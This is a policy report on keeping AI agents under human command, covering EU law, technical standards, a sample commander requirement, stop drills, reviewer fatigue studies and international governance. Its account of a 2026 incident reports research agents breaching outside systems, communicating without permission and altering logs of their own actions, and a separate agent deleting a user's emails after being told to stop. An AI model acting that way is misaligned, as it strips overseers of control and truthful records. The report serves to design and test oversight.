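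Companies also have longer to prepare than lawmakers first intended. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for those inside regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education (16 months later), and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products (a year later).

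Even then, Article 14 will apply only to high-risk AI systems, not to frontier models as such. The Act identifies high-risk systems mostly by their intended purpose, and a frontier model has no single purpose. If a company uses one to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool is high-risk and needs human oversight. If another company uses the same model as an agent to maintain its software, Article 14 will usually not apply, even though the agent might be able to do more damage.

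Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which the delay does not affect, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. None of those duties requires a human commander for the agents built on the models. Regulating by use is sensible because a model's danger depends greatly on what people do with it, but it works less well for an agent that can choose among thousands of uses during a single task.

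Article 14 also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Europe's main law on human oversight therefore does not cover the weapons that prompted the demand for meaningful human control.

### What the technical standards add

ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for technical standards, use more exact engineering language for some of this in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200. It covers how a controller observes a system's state, changes that state and takes over control, and what resources the takeover uses. It also includes sections on how to test whether control is effective. An evaluator could use these ideas to examine the handover from an agent to a person, who may not yet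 know what the agent was doing.

However, TS 8200 defines the controller as "a human or another external agent", so one AI system supervising another could count as control. That is reasonable for engineering, because software can stop a runaway process faster than a person can. But a company could show that its system is highly controllable under TS 8200 and still have nobody in command. A standard on human command can borrow the engineering from TS 8200, provided it separately specifies which people are in charge.

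The closest international document on human command is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The German standards body DIN lists it as a draft international standard, open for public comment until 16 February 2026. Even the finished version would be guidance, as its title indicates, so it would be a weak basis for deciding that a company had failed to comply.

A European draft may prove more useful for checking compliance. The human oversight part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, prEN 18229-3, sets requirements as well as guidance and applies across sectors. The British standards body BSI dates the draft to 30 July in its listing, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may have little effect on a model still in training.

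### A specimen requirement

The following requirement is for an agent that can run code on a company network. All the figures are invented.

> 1. **Commander.** Before the agent starts, the company must name one employee as its commander, and a deputy for any hours when the commander is off duty. Both must have authority to change or end the task without asking anyone, and must have passed a test on what the agent can do, how it has failed before and what it can reach on this network. The commander is accountable for the agent's use.
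> 2. **Authorised goal.** The commander must sign a written task with a result that others can check and an end date.
> 3. **Permitted scope.** The task must list the systems, data and internet addresses the agent may use. Controls that the agent cannot change must block everything else.
> 4. **Approval.** The commander or deputy must approve in advance any action that would delete data without a backup, change permissions or security settings, send data or code outside the network, or start another agent. Each request must state the action, the reason and how to reverse it. If a request gets no answer, the agent must not take the action.
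> 5. **Who may stop it.** The commander, the deputy and anyone on the security team may stop the agent. The company must not punish anyone for stopping it in good faith.
> 6. **Time to stop.** Within 30 seconds of a stop order, the agent and every process it started must stop acting, and its accounts must stop working. This must not depend on the agent's cooperation.
> 7. **Log.** The company must record every command, approval, refusal and stop order in a place the agent cannot alter, and keep the record for two years.
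> 8. **Check.** Each year, and after any change to the model, its tools or its permissions, an accredited evaluator must attempt 300 actions outside the permitted scope and give 300 stop orders under varied conditions. The evaluator must also compare a sample of actions with the log. The agent fails if any forbidden action succeeds, any stop takes more than 30 seconds or any sampled action is missing from the log. The company must then suspend the agent until it passes.

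"Install the listed security updates on these 40 test servers by Friday" would be an acceptable goal, but "Keep the network healthy" would not, because an agent could use it to justify almost anything, including disabling a colleague's account.

The time limit and the approval list depend on each other. An agent that runs two commands a second can run 60 in the 30 seconds allowed for stopping it. If all 60 are reversible, the company can undo them. If one of them deletes the only copy of a database, stopping the agent won't recover the data, so somebody has to approve that kind of action beforehand. The right limit also depends on the system, since 30 seconds would be far too long for an agent that trades shares.

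Putting every action on the approval list would be a mistake. If an agent made 400 requests a day and each needed 30 seconds of attention, the commander would spend more than three hours a day on them, and people who approve requests at that rate tend to stop reading them. The permitted scope should deal with most dangers automatically and leave only a few decisions for a person.

The specimen also gives the security team power to stop the agent, because a commander who wants the task finished may hesitate. Stopping the agent can also do harm, for instance by interrupting an update, so the evaluator should check that the network is in a safe state afterwards. Even if 300 test stops all succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and that bound applies only if the test conditions resembled real use.

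The Pentagon already has rules for software development that resemble parts of the specimen. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in effect since 8 September requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. The instruction also makes developers and their teams fully accountable for code they produce with AI, and requires a record of the models they used. A large organisation evidently considers such rules workable. But sharing accountability across a team is weaker than assigning it to a named commander, and reviewing code before use does not ensure that anyone can stop an agent already running.

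### Who decides on training and internal use

A company that applied the specimen only to its customers' agents would miss much of the danger. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal during internal work, at around 11 a.m. or noon in San Francisco, where the company is based. Staff there were presumably at work, but OpenAI found the breach only later.

Existing rules on human control are weak at this stage. The expert group's text on weapons no longer mentions design and development. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns oversight while a system is in use, and the Act's exemption for research and testing covers much of the period before that. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a company's own use of a system can count as putting it into service. Article 14 would therefore cover a developer's own hiring tool, but probably not its research agents, which are unlikely to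 be high-risk under the Act.

A standard should therefore assign each major decision to somebody before the work begins. One possible division is:

| Decision | Who decides | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | An executive outside the research team, appointed by the board | A forecast of the model's abilities, and written conditions for halting the run |
| Give a model in training tools or internet access | The run's named commander, within limits set by that executive | A successful test of the isolation and the stop mechanism |
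| Let staff use the model internally | The same executive, after written advice from the head of safety | Dangerous-capability results for that version |
| Let agents change training code, monitoring or safeguards | A board committee sets the limits; a named person approves each change to monitoring or safeguards | An independent evaluator's assessment |
| Release the model | The chief executive | Completed evaluations and an accurate system card |

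The executive should be outside the research team because a researcher who has spent months preparing a run has strong reasons to let it continue. For the same reason, the executive's bonus should not depend on the release date. Evaluators should see the evidence but not make the decisions, or they would later have to assess their own choices.

A frontier developer runs far too many experiments for an executive to approve each one, and the table does not require that. The executive can approve a class of experiments with fixed limits on tools, computing power and network access, and leave a named commander to run them. Only an experiment that exceeds the limits needs a new decision. Some research would still be slower, particularly when an agent needs the open internet to do anything useful. The delay seems reasonable, because the owners of the websites the agent might attack have no say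 in whether the experiment goes ahead.

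## Testing whether people can direct and stop AI systems in practice

A company can name a commander, set limits and install a stop button, and its agents may still do lasting damage before anyone presses the button. A stop only helps if it comes early enough:

> time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm

The time to notice runs from the agent's first step outside its limits until someone with authority to act knows about it. The time to decide ends when that person gives an order, and the time to stop ends when every copy of the agent has stopped acting. Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it with reasonable effort and expense, for instance once private data has left a network.

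Suppose staff need 10 minutes to notice a problem, 20 minutes to decide what to do and 30 seconds to stop the agent. They can prevent harm that takes two hours to become permanent, but not harm that takes 15 minutes. A faster stop button would make almost no difference. Only blocking the action or requiring approval in advance can prevent immediate harm, such as the deletion of the only copy of a database.

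### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face failed this condition by days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* give the dates.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff linked it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
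| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI received another alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down the whole family of research models involved |
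| 29 July | OpenAI shut down one more version that it had since found |

OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. By then, even deciding to stop them and doing so instantly would have been too late to help Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which a Redwood Research employee helped carry out, found that about 700 agents took part. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, but METR does not know why they ended.

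The failure went beyond slow detection on 20 July. Staff had noticed trouble two weeks before the attack and decided to let the test continue. When OpenAI opened its security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not grasp how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as both missing the signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some signals should have led to an earlier response. The account of who knew what comes from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response.

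The shutdown was also slow. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took about four days to report that the model family was shut down, and ten days to find the last version. At that pace, an order on 11 July to shut down the whole family would have taken full effect only after the attack was over. Stopping only the hacking test seems to have been much quicker, and might have been enough.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because doubt leads to a pause, whereas in June the test continued. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If both steps take the full time, an agent that runs two commands a second could run 7,200 before anyone orders a pause. The rule would protect against a two-day attack but not a 40-minute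 one, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants to build fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

### How many reviewers a company would need

People can also command agents by approving risky actions in advance, but there can quickly be too many actions to review. Suppose a company's agents take 60,000 consequential actions a day and a person needs 90 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take 1,500 hours a day, or about 190 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If software sends only 1% of the actions for approval, reviewing those 600 would take 15 hours a day, which about two people could do.

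Two people would not be enough, because agents also run at night. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. Without them, a request that arrives in the evening waits until morning, and somebody will be tempted to approve it without checking it.

The sorting, or triage, also misses some dangerous actions. If it flags 90% of them and reviewers catch 70% of those flagged, the two steps together catch 63%. Better reviewers could not raise the total above 90%, because they never see the rest. If 10 of the day's 60,000 actions are dangerous, reviewers will see nine of them among 591 harmless ones. They would have to stay alert for something that turns up about once in 67 requests.

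Triage is still the only practical approach at this scale. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a version in which software handles low-risk decisions, while high-risk ones need human validation and an audit trail. A company that uses triage should have to measure how much danger the software's sorting catches and how much the human review catches, because a statement that "a human approves all high-risk actions" gives neither figure.

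### What reviewers catch

Reviewers may catch far less than 70%. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
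|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the advice was wrong. The gap in accuracy between good and bad advice arises both because good advice helps and because bad advice misleads. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* praises the study's design but cautions that the figures don't transfer directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI system.

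Experience gave more protection in a smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each of those percentages is based on only 30 readings. Expertise probably helps, but the mammography results suggest that a standard shouldn't rely on it alone.

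Approving an agent's commands is a different task from reading scans, and the evidence on it is newer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is more informative because it shows that they do object when they have something worth reading.

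Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, and people guarding their own systems might do better. If they did no better, the two-step review above would catch 12% of dangerous actions instead of 63%.

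Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully checked the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with 43% among those who did not. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after adjusting for usage. The sample was not representative and the answers are self-reported, though developers have little obvious reason to exaggerate their own carelessness. The results suggest that training in risk awareness would be a weak remedy.

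Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without checking them closely. This finding fits Anthropic's figure on plans and suggests that a permission request should show the exact changes.

Rules written in advance can reduce the number of approval requests, but only if they allow or forbid actions outright. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 AI agent actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who judged every action without setting rules. They had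 chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred the decision. A person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

### Tests that a standard could require

An evaluator can measure most of this inside a company. The first step is to secretly add harmless imitations of dangerous requests to the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they refuse. If one request in every hundred is planted, a team that handles 600 requests a day would see 100 planted ones in about 17 days. If the team caught 70, its true catch rate would probably lie between 60% and 78%. The evaluator should spread the planted requests across shifts, because Anthropic's testers got much worse as sessions went on, and should include cases in which the software recommends the wrong answer, as in the mammography experiment.

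Stop drills measure the time condition. The evaluator should start the clock when a simulated agent first oversteps. Many drills would start it only when someone gives the order to stop, which leaves out the two steps that failed at OpenAI. The evaluator should record the time for each of the three steps separately. Some drills should come unannounced and at awkward hours, because the Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday and the June alert had also come on a Saturday. In other drills, the person on call should fail to answer, so that the deputy has to act. A drill ends only when the evaluator has checked every running copy, including versions that staff have forgotten.

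The stop mechanism must also work without relying on the agent to follow instructions. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Evaluators should test directing an agent separately from stopping it, because people more often want to correct a task than end it. They could let an agent start updating 40 servers, then have the commander remove 10 from the task. They would count how many of the 10 the agent still touched and check whether any agents it had started received the new instruction.

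The override rate, the share of an agent's requests that people refuse, is easy to measure but also easy to misread. A rate of 3% might mean that the agent makes few bad requests or that nobody is reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval can reflect fatigue and that tools should not treat it as a lasting preference. A standard shouldn't set a target for refusals, because reviewers could meet it by refusing at random. A very low rate should instead prompt an evaluator to check how often reviewers refuse requests with planted errors. If they refuse 1% of real requests but 80% of planted ones, the low rate suggests that few real requests need refusing.

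The same data could be used to set staffing limits. At 90 seconds each, a reviewer can handle at most 40 requests an hour. A company could also measure how far into a shift its own reviewers start to miss planted errors, and end the shift before then. More importantly, the agents must wait when the queue grows, because otherwise reviewers will have to read faster.

The hardest thing to test is whether a person's authority is real. A company may let staff stop a small experiment for a drill, yet expect them to ask permission before interrupting a training run that costs millions. At least one drill a year should therefore involve an expensive run, with the board's consent. The evaluator should also read the records of every past request to stop something, to see who decided, how long it took and what later happened to the person who asked. If nobody has ever stopped an expensive run, it may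 be because nothing went wrong or because staff were afraid to do it. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that its old rules were somewhat unclear.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly protect the company that built the system by taking the blame for its failure.

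Her objection applies to a rule that every agent must have a named commander. A company could send a junior commander 600 approval requests a day, then blame that person for approving the one that went wrong. OpenAI could easily have used the on-call staff who advised against stopping its test in June as a crumple zone. In its reports, it instead blames weaknesses in how it escalated warnings, which is fairer because those staff were working within a process that other people had designed.

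Green (2022) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. He argued that these policies give a false sense of security and let both agencies and vendors shirk accountability. Yet Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that "a human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

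Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The agency could go ahead only if the justification then passed democratic review. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent would be a board or regulator that sees the results of planted-error tests and stop drills and can refuse deployment. If reviewers catch 12% of planted errors, the institution should reject the plan, and nobody should be able to blame a reviewer later for missing an error.

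A committee can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody has any. A standard can avoid this by holding both the institution and the commander responsible. The institution answers for whether the job was possible, including staffing, tools and time. The commander answers for how they did it, but only if drills have shown that a competent person could have succeeded. An executive who overrules a commander's order to stop should take over responsibility from that moment, and the log should record it.

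### What AI monitors can do

These results are a reason not to rely on people alone. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but they were not running on those tests. The claim is plausible but probably slightly overstates the monitors' performance, since OpenAI tuned them knowing what had happened.

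Monitors can help people without taking over their authority, but the result depends on who has the last word. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier and the testers judged the same 1,053 commands, so the counts allow a comparison of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks by itself | 937 (89%) |
| Either the classifier or the person can block | 943 (90%) |
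| The classifier only warns, and the person decides | 137 (13%) |

The last row is too pessimistic, because people would presumably check a command more carefully if it carried a warning. But a rule that lets a tired reviewer override every block could remove most of the protection. It is better to let the monitor stop an agent without asking anyone, and to let only a person with authority restart the agent or widen its limits. If the monitor is wrong, the company loses some time, but a person still decides what happens next.

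People must also decide what the monitor counts as dangerous, or its maker will in effect command the agent. Anthropic's classifier became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Customers can add their own prohibitions and administrators can switch it off, but anyone who never opens the settings accepts Anthropic's judgement about what is safe. Anthropic's judgement may well be better than their own by the fiftieth request. For an agent on a company network, though, the commander should have to read and sign the rules before the agent starts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

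Monitors can also be fooled. METR found that agents in the July incident looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it examined were false in places, though only on a small scale. METR also had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable", because three people could not read all the material. A monitor therefore needs records that the agents cannot change, and evaluators should plant errors for the monitor as well as for the reviewers. Apollo Research did roughly this for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

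## Making the standards global: who writes, recognises and enforces them

If an evaluator in California finds that a company's reviewers miss most planted errors, a regulator in Brussels or Nairobi can use that result only if it trusts the evaluator and the test. Without that trust, each country has to repeat the test, and many countries lack the staff or the bargaining power to do so.

### From a draft to a binding rule

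ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, is the best-known international standard on AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation has for handling the risks of the AI it builds or uses.

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain, and each country has one vote. A new project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least five of them (four in a small committee) must promise to send experts. The experts may then spend two or three years on the text. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The second condition is usually the stricter one. If 32 participating countries vote and no one else does,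 22 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the draft fails because the ten votes against are 31% of the total, and it would need 24 in favour to pass.

Under these rules, no government can pass a standard alone, but the countries that send the most experts write much of the text that everyone else votes on.

At this stage the standard is still voluntary. National standards bodies may adopt it, and so may CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, whose members must then withdraw any conflicting national standards. A bank can require in its contracts that AI software suppliers be certified, and a law can refer to the standard. Under the AI Act, if a company follows a standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU's committees began a separate quality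 management standard for this purpose, prEN 18286, instead of using 42001, because the Act protects people's safety and rights, while 42001 is built around an organisation's own objectives.

A certifier audits the company for compliance, and a national accreditation body checks the certifier. In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what certifiers of AI management systems must be able to do. There is still no equivalent standard for evaluators who test frontier models.

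Accreditation bodies review one another's work under international arrangements so that certificates issued in one country can be trusted in others. These arrangements don't oblige foreign regulators to accept the certificates.

### What a 42001 certificate covers

An auditor for 42001 checks whether a company has assessed its AI risks, assigned responsibility, audited itself and corrected the problems it found. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept. It may also leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it justifies doing so.

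Suppose a company's procedure requires it to test every new model for hacking ability and send the result to a risk committee. A model scores very high, and the committee discusses the result, records its reasons for accepting the risk and approves the release. An auditor could find no fault because the company followed its procedure, even though customers would get a model that is good at hacking.

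Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001. In 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations' systems during tests. The standard sets no limit on what a model may do, so the break-ins do not show that the auditor made a mistake. The certificate is still useful, because a company without records or clear responsibilities could not pass most tests of disclosure, accountability or human command, and an audit of its management would reveal those gaps fairly cheaply. A regulator should treat the certificate as a starting point and require separate tests of the model, its safeguards and the people in command of it.

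### Trade law and mutual recognition

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards some legal force. Members must base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If a regulation has such an aim and follows an international standard, the WTO presumes that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A smaller country can also use an international standard to challenge a larger market's rules, as Peru did in 2002. It defeated an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, because an international food standard allowed the name for other species too.

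The agreement would do less for AI. It covers goods, such as a medical device that contains a model. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO's rules on technical standards for services are weaker. Members can also invoke national security, as they probably would for the most capable models. Since 2019 the WTO has had no working appeals body, so a government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing.

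The agreement also encourages members to accept one another's test results. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but lets approved bodies in the other country check compliance with them. Under the AI Act, for example, a foreign body can assess high-risk systems in place of an EU-approved one if its country has an agreement with the EU.

Recognition takes time even where inspection is a mature profession. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that included inspections of medicine factories. They had to revise that part in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration finished recognising all EU countries' inspectorates only in July 2019, 21 years after the signing. AI evaluators have fewer settled methods than drug inspectors, so early agreements should be narrow.

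If each pair of countries needed its own agreement, ten countries would need 45 agreements and the UN's 193 member states would need 18,528. At that scale, the only practical arrangement is a common set of rules that any qualified country can join.

### What the existing bodies can do

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Run joint tests and publish shared methods | Order a company to grant access, or bind its members |
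| UN Scientific Panel | Assess the evidence for every UN member | Prescribe policies or inspect companies |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring governments and others together to discuss common approaches | Adopt binding rules |
| ITU | Issue technical recommendations | Make governments or companies follow them |
| CEN and CENELEC | Write standards that help companies show compliance with EU law | Penalise companies, or give their standards legal effect without the Commission |
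| US–China dialogue | Exchange information and warnings | Bind companies or other countries |

The Network, which wrote the guidance on automated tests, began in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU. The founders included Kenya, Singapore and the United States, but not China. The Network is the most natural place to work out when one country can rely on another's test, though any agreement there would leave out China, one of the two leading AI powers.

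The UN bodies have the opposite problem, since nearly every country belongs but agreement is hard. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported from Geneva in July, during the first Global Dialogue and a larger AI summit. The 40-member Scientific Panel had just warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it was too late to act. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The Dialogue and the series of government-led AI summits both meet again in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

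Europe's standards committees have the most direct route into law, but they have been slow. In 2023 the Commission asked them to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline, which was one of the main reasons the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The delay suggests that a global standard would be hard to write quickly, because these committees had the advantages of a law, a deadline and a fairly similar group of countries.

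### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, calls the subject "AI". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls it "super intelligence". The difference may matter, because a channel for "super intelligence" incidents could exclude an ordinary AI agent that did serious damage.

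US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks. In November Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he also expected to discuss pre-release checks and human authority over consequential decisions, though China's public summary listed neither. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next meeting. Neither government appears to have published an outcome.

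The incident channel leaves unanswered most of the six questions that a requirement must settle. The two governments have not said publicly who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what the other side should do after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The Medicare breach shows that this worry is realistic. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese government website, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from an American company's systems and could reasonably have suspected espionage.

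A hotline would not have helped them much, because OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach and a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. He suggested unauthorised access to websites in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would include the Medicare breach, which Chan's would probably leave out. Triolo's seems better, since a misunderstanding can start before anyone gets hurt.

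The leaders also reached an understanding on weapons when they met again in November. Bessent said both agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said the agreement covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, which is much broader. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so none can settle which he meant. Either version requires only that a person be involved, which falls well short of command. The agreement is still a useful political signal, and the two governments could build on it by writing down which decisions it covers.

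### What the main players want

The US government opposes binding global rules. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. But he said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements are compatible if he meant parallel national rules, but he does not seem to have explained. At home his administration has preferred voluntary commitments such as the White House accord.

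Serious arguments support the American position. Bodies that need wide agreement move slowly, while AI changes within months. Some governments would use a global regulator to demand censorship or to learn a rival's secrets. A careful country could also be bound by rules that a less careful one ignored. These are good reasons to keep enforcement national and to check compliance, but not reasons to reject common definitions or test methods, which leave each government free to decide what to do with the results.

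The EU instead applies its law to any company that sells AI in Europe, wherever the company is based. It can do this without waiting for a treaty, and companies may find it simpler to follow European rules everywhere. But the effect depends on access to Europe's market, and a company can withhold a model from Europe or follow the European rules only for European customers.

China wants the UN at the centre of global AI governance and in July 2025 proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. It also works hard on technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models. Stokel-Walker reported that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a testing system, and that Chinese experts lead a new ITU group on AI in robots and other physical machines. Arnaud Taddei,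 who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

A benchmark can be technically sound whoever drafts it, so it would be a mistake to dismiss this work as propaganda. But the drafters choose which dangers a benchmark measures. A test suite that checked a model's accuracy but barely tested whether people can stop it would mislead regulators. Countries that dislike China's influence could send more experts of their own.

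Industry mostly wants one set of rules. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that linked international standards give companies credibility and access to markets. The public also has an interest in common rules. If 40 countries each required an evaluation by five people for six weeks, a single model would require 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 evaluators for a year. There are too few qualified evaluators for that, and most would be repeating one another's work. But companies may press for the least demanding rules, so a common standard should set a minimum that countries can exceed.

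### Aviation and nuclear comparisons

People who want an international AI agency usually point to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model.

| | Aviation (ICAO) | Nuclear material (IAEA) | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inspected? | How well each country oversees its airlines, aircraft and airports | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Some models and company practices |
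| Who inspects? | ICAO audits governments; national authorities inspect airlines and certify aircraft | The agency's own inspectors | Companies, evaluators they mostly choose, and a few governments |
| What follows from failure? | ICAO publishes serious concerns, and other countries may restrict flights | The agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council | Whatever national law provides; nothing international |

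ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Its 193 member countries agree on minimum standards, and a country that departs from one must notify the others. In June 2015, ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. The United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes there. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, but the United States didn't restore the rating until 2025. ICAO's finding had consequences for Thai airlines because other countries control access to their own airports.

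An international body could audit national AI regulators in a similar way, checking whether they have enough staff, read the reports they receive and investigate incidents. It would never need to see a model's weights, which removes much of the objection about secrets. If a regulator failed the audit, other countries could stop accepting its evaluation reports. This threat would be weaker than in aviation, because aircraft have to land in the countries they serve, whereas a model hosted in a country that ignores the standard can still reach users elsewhere over the internet.

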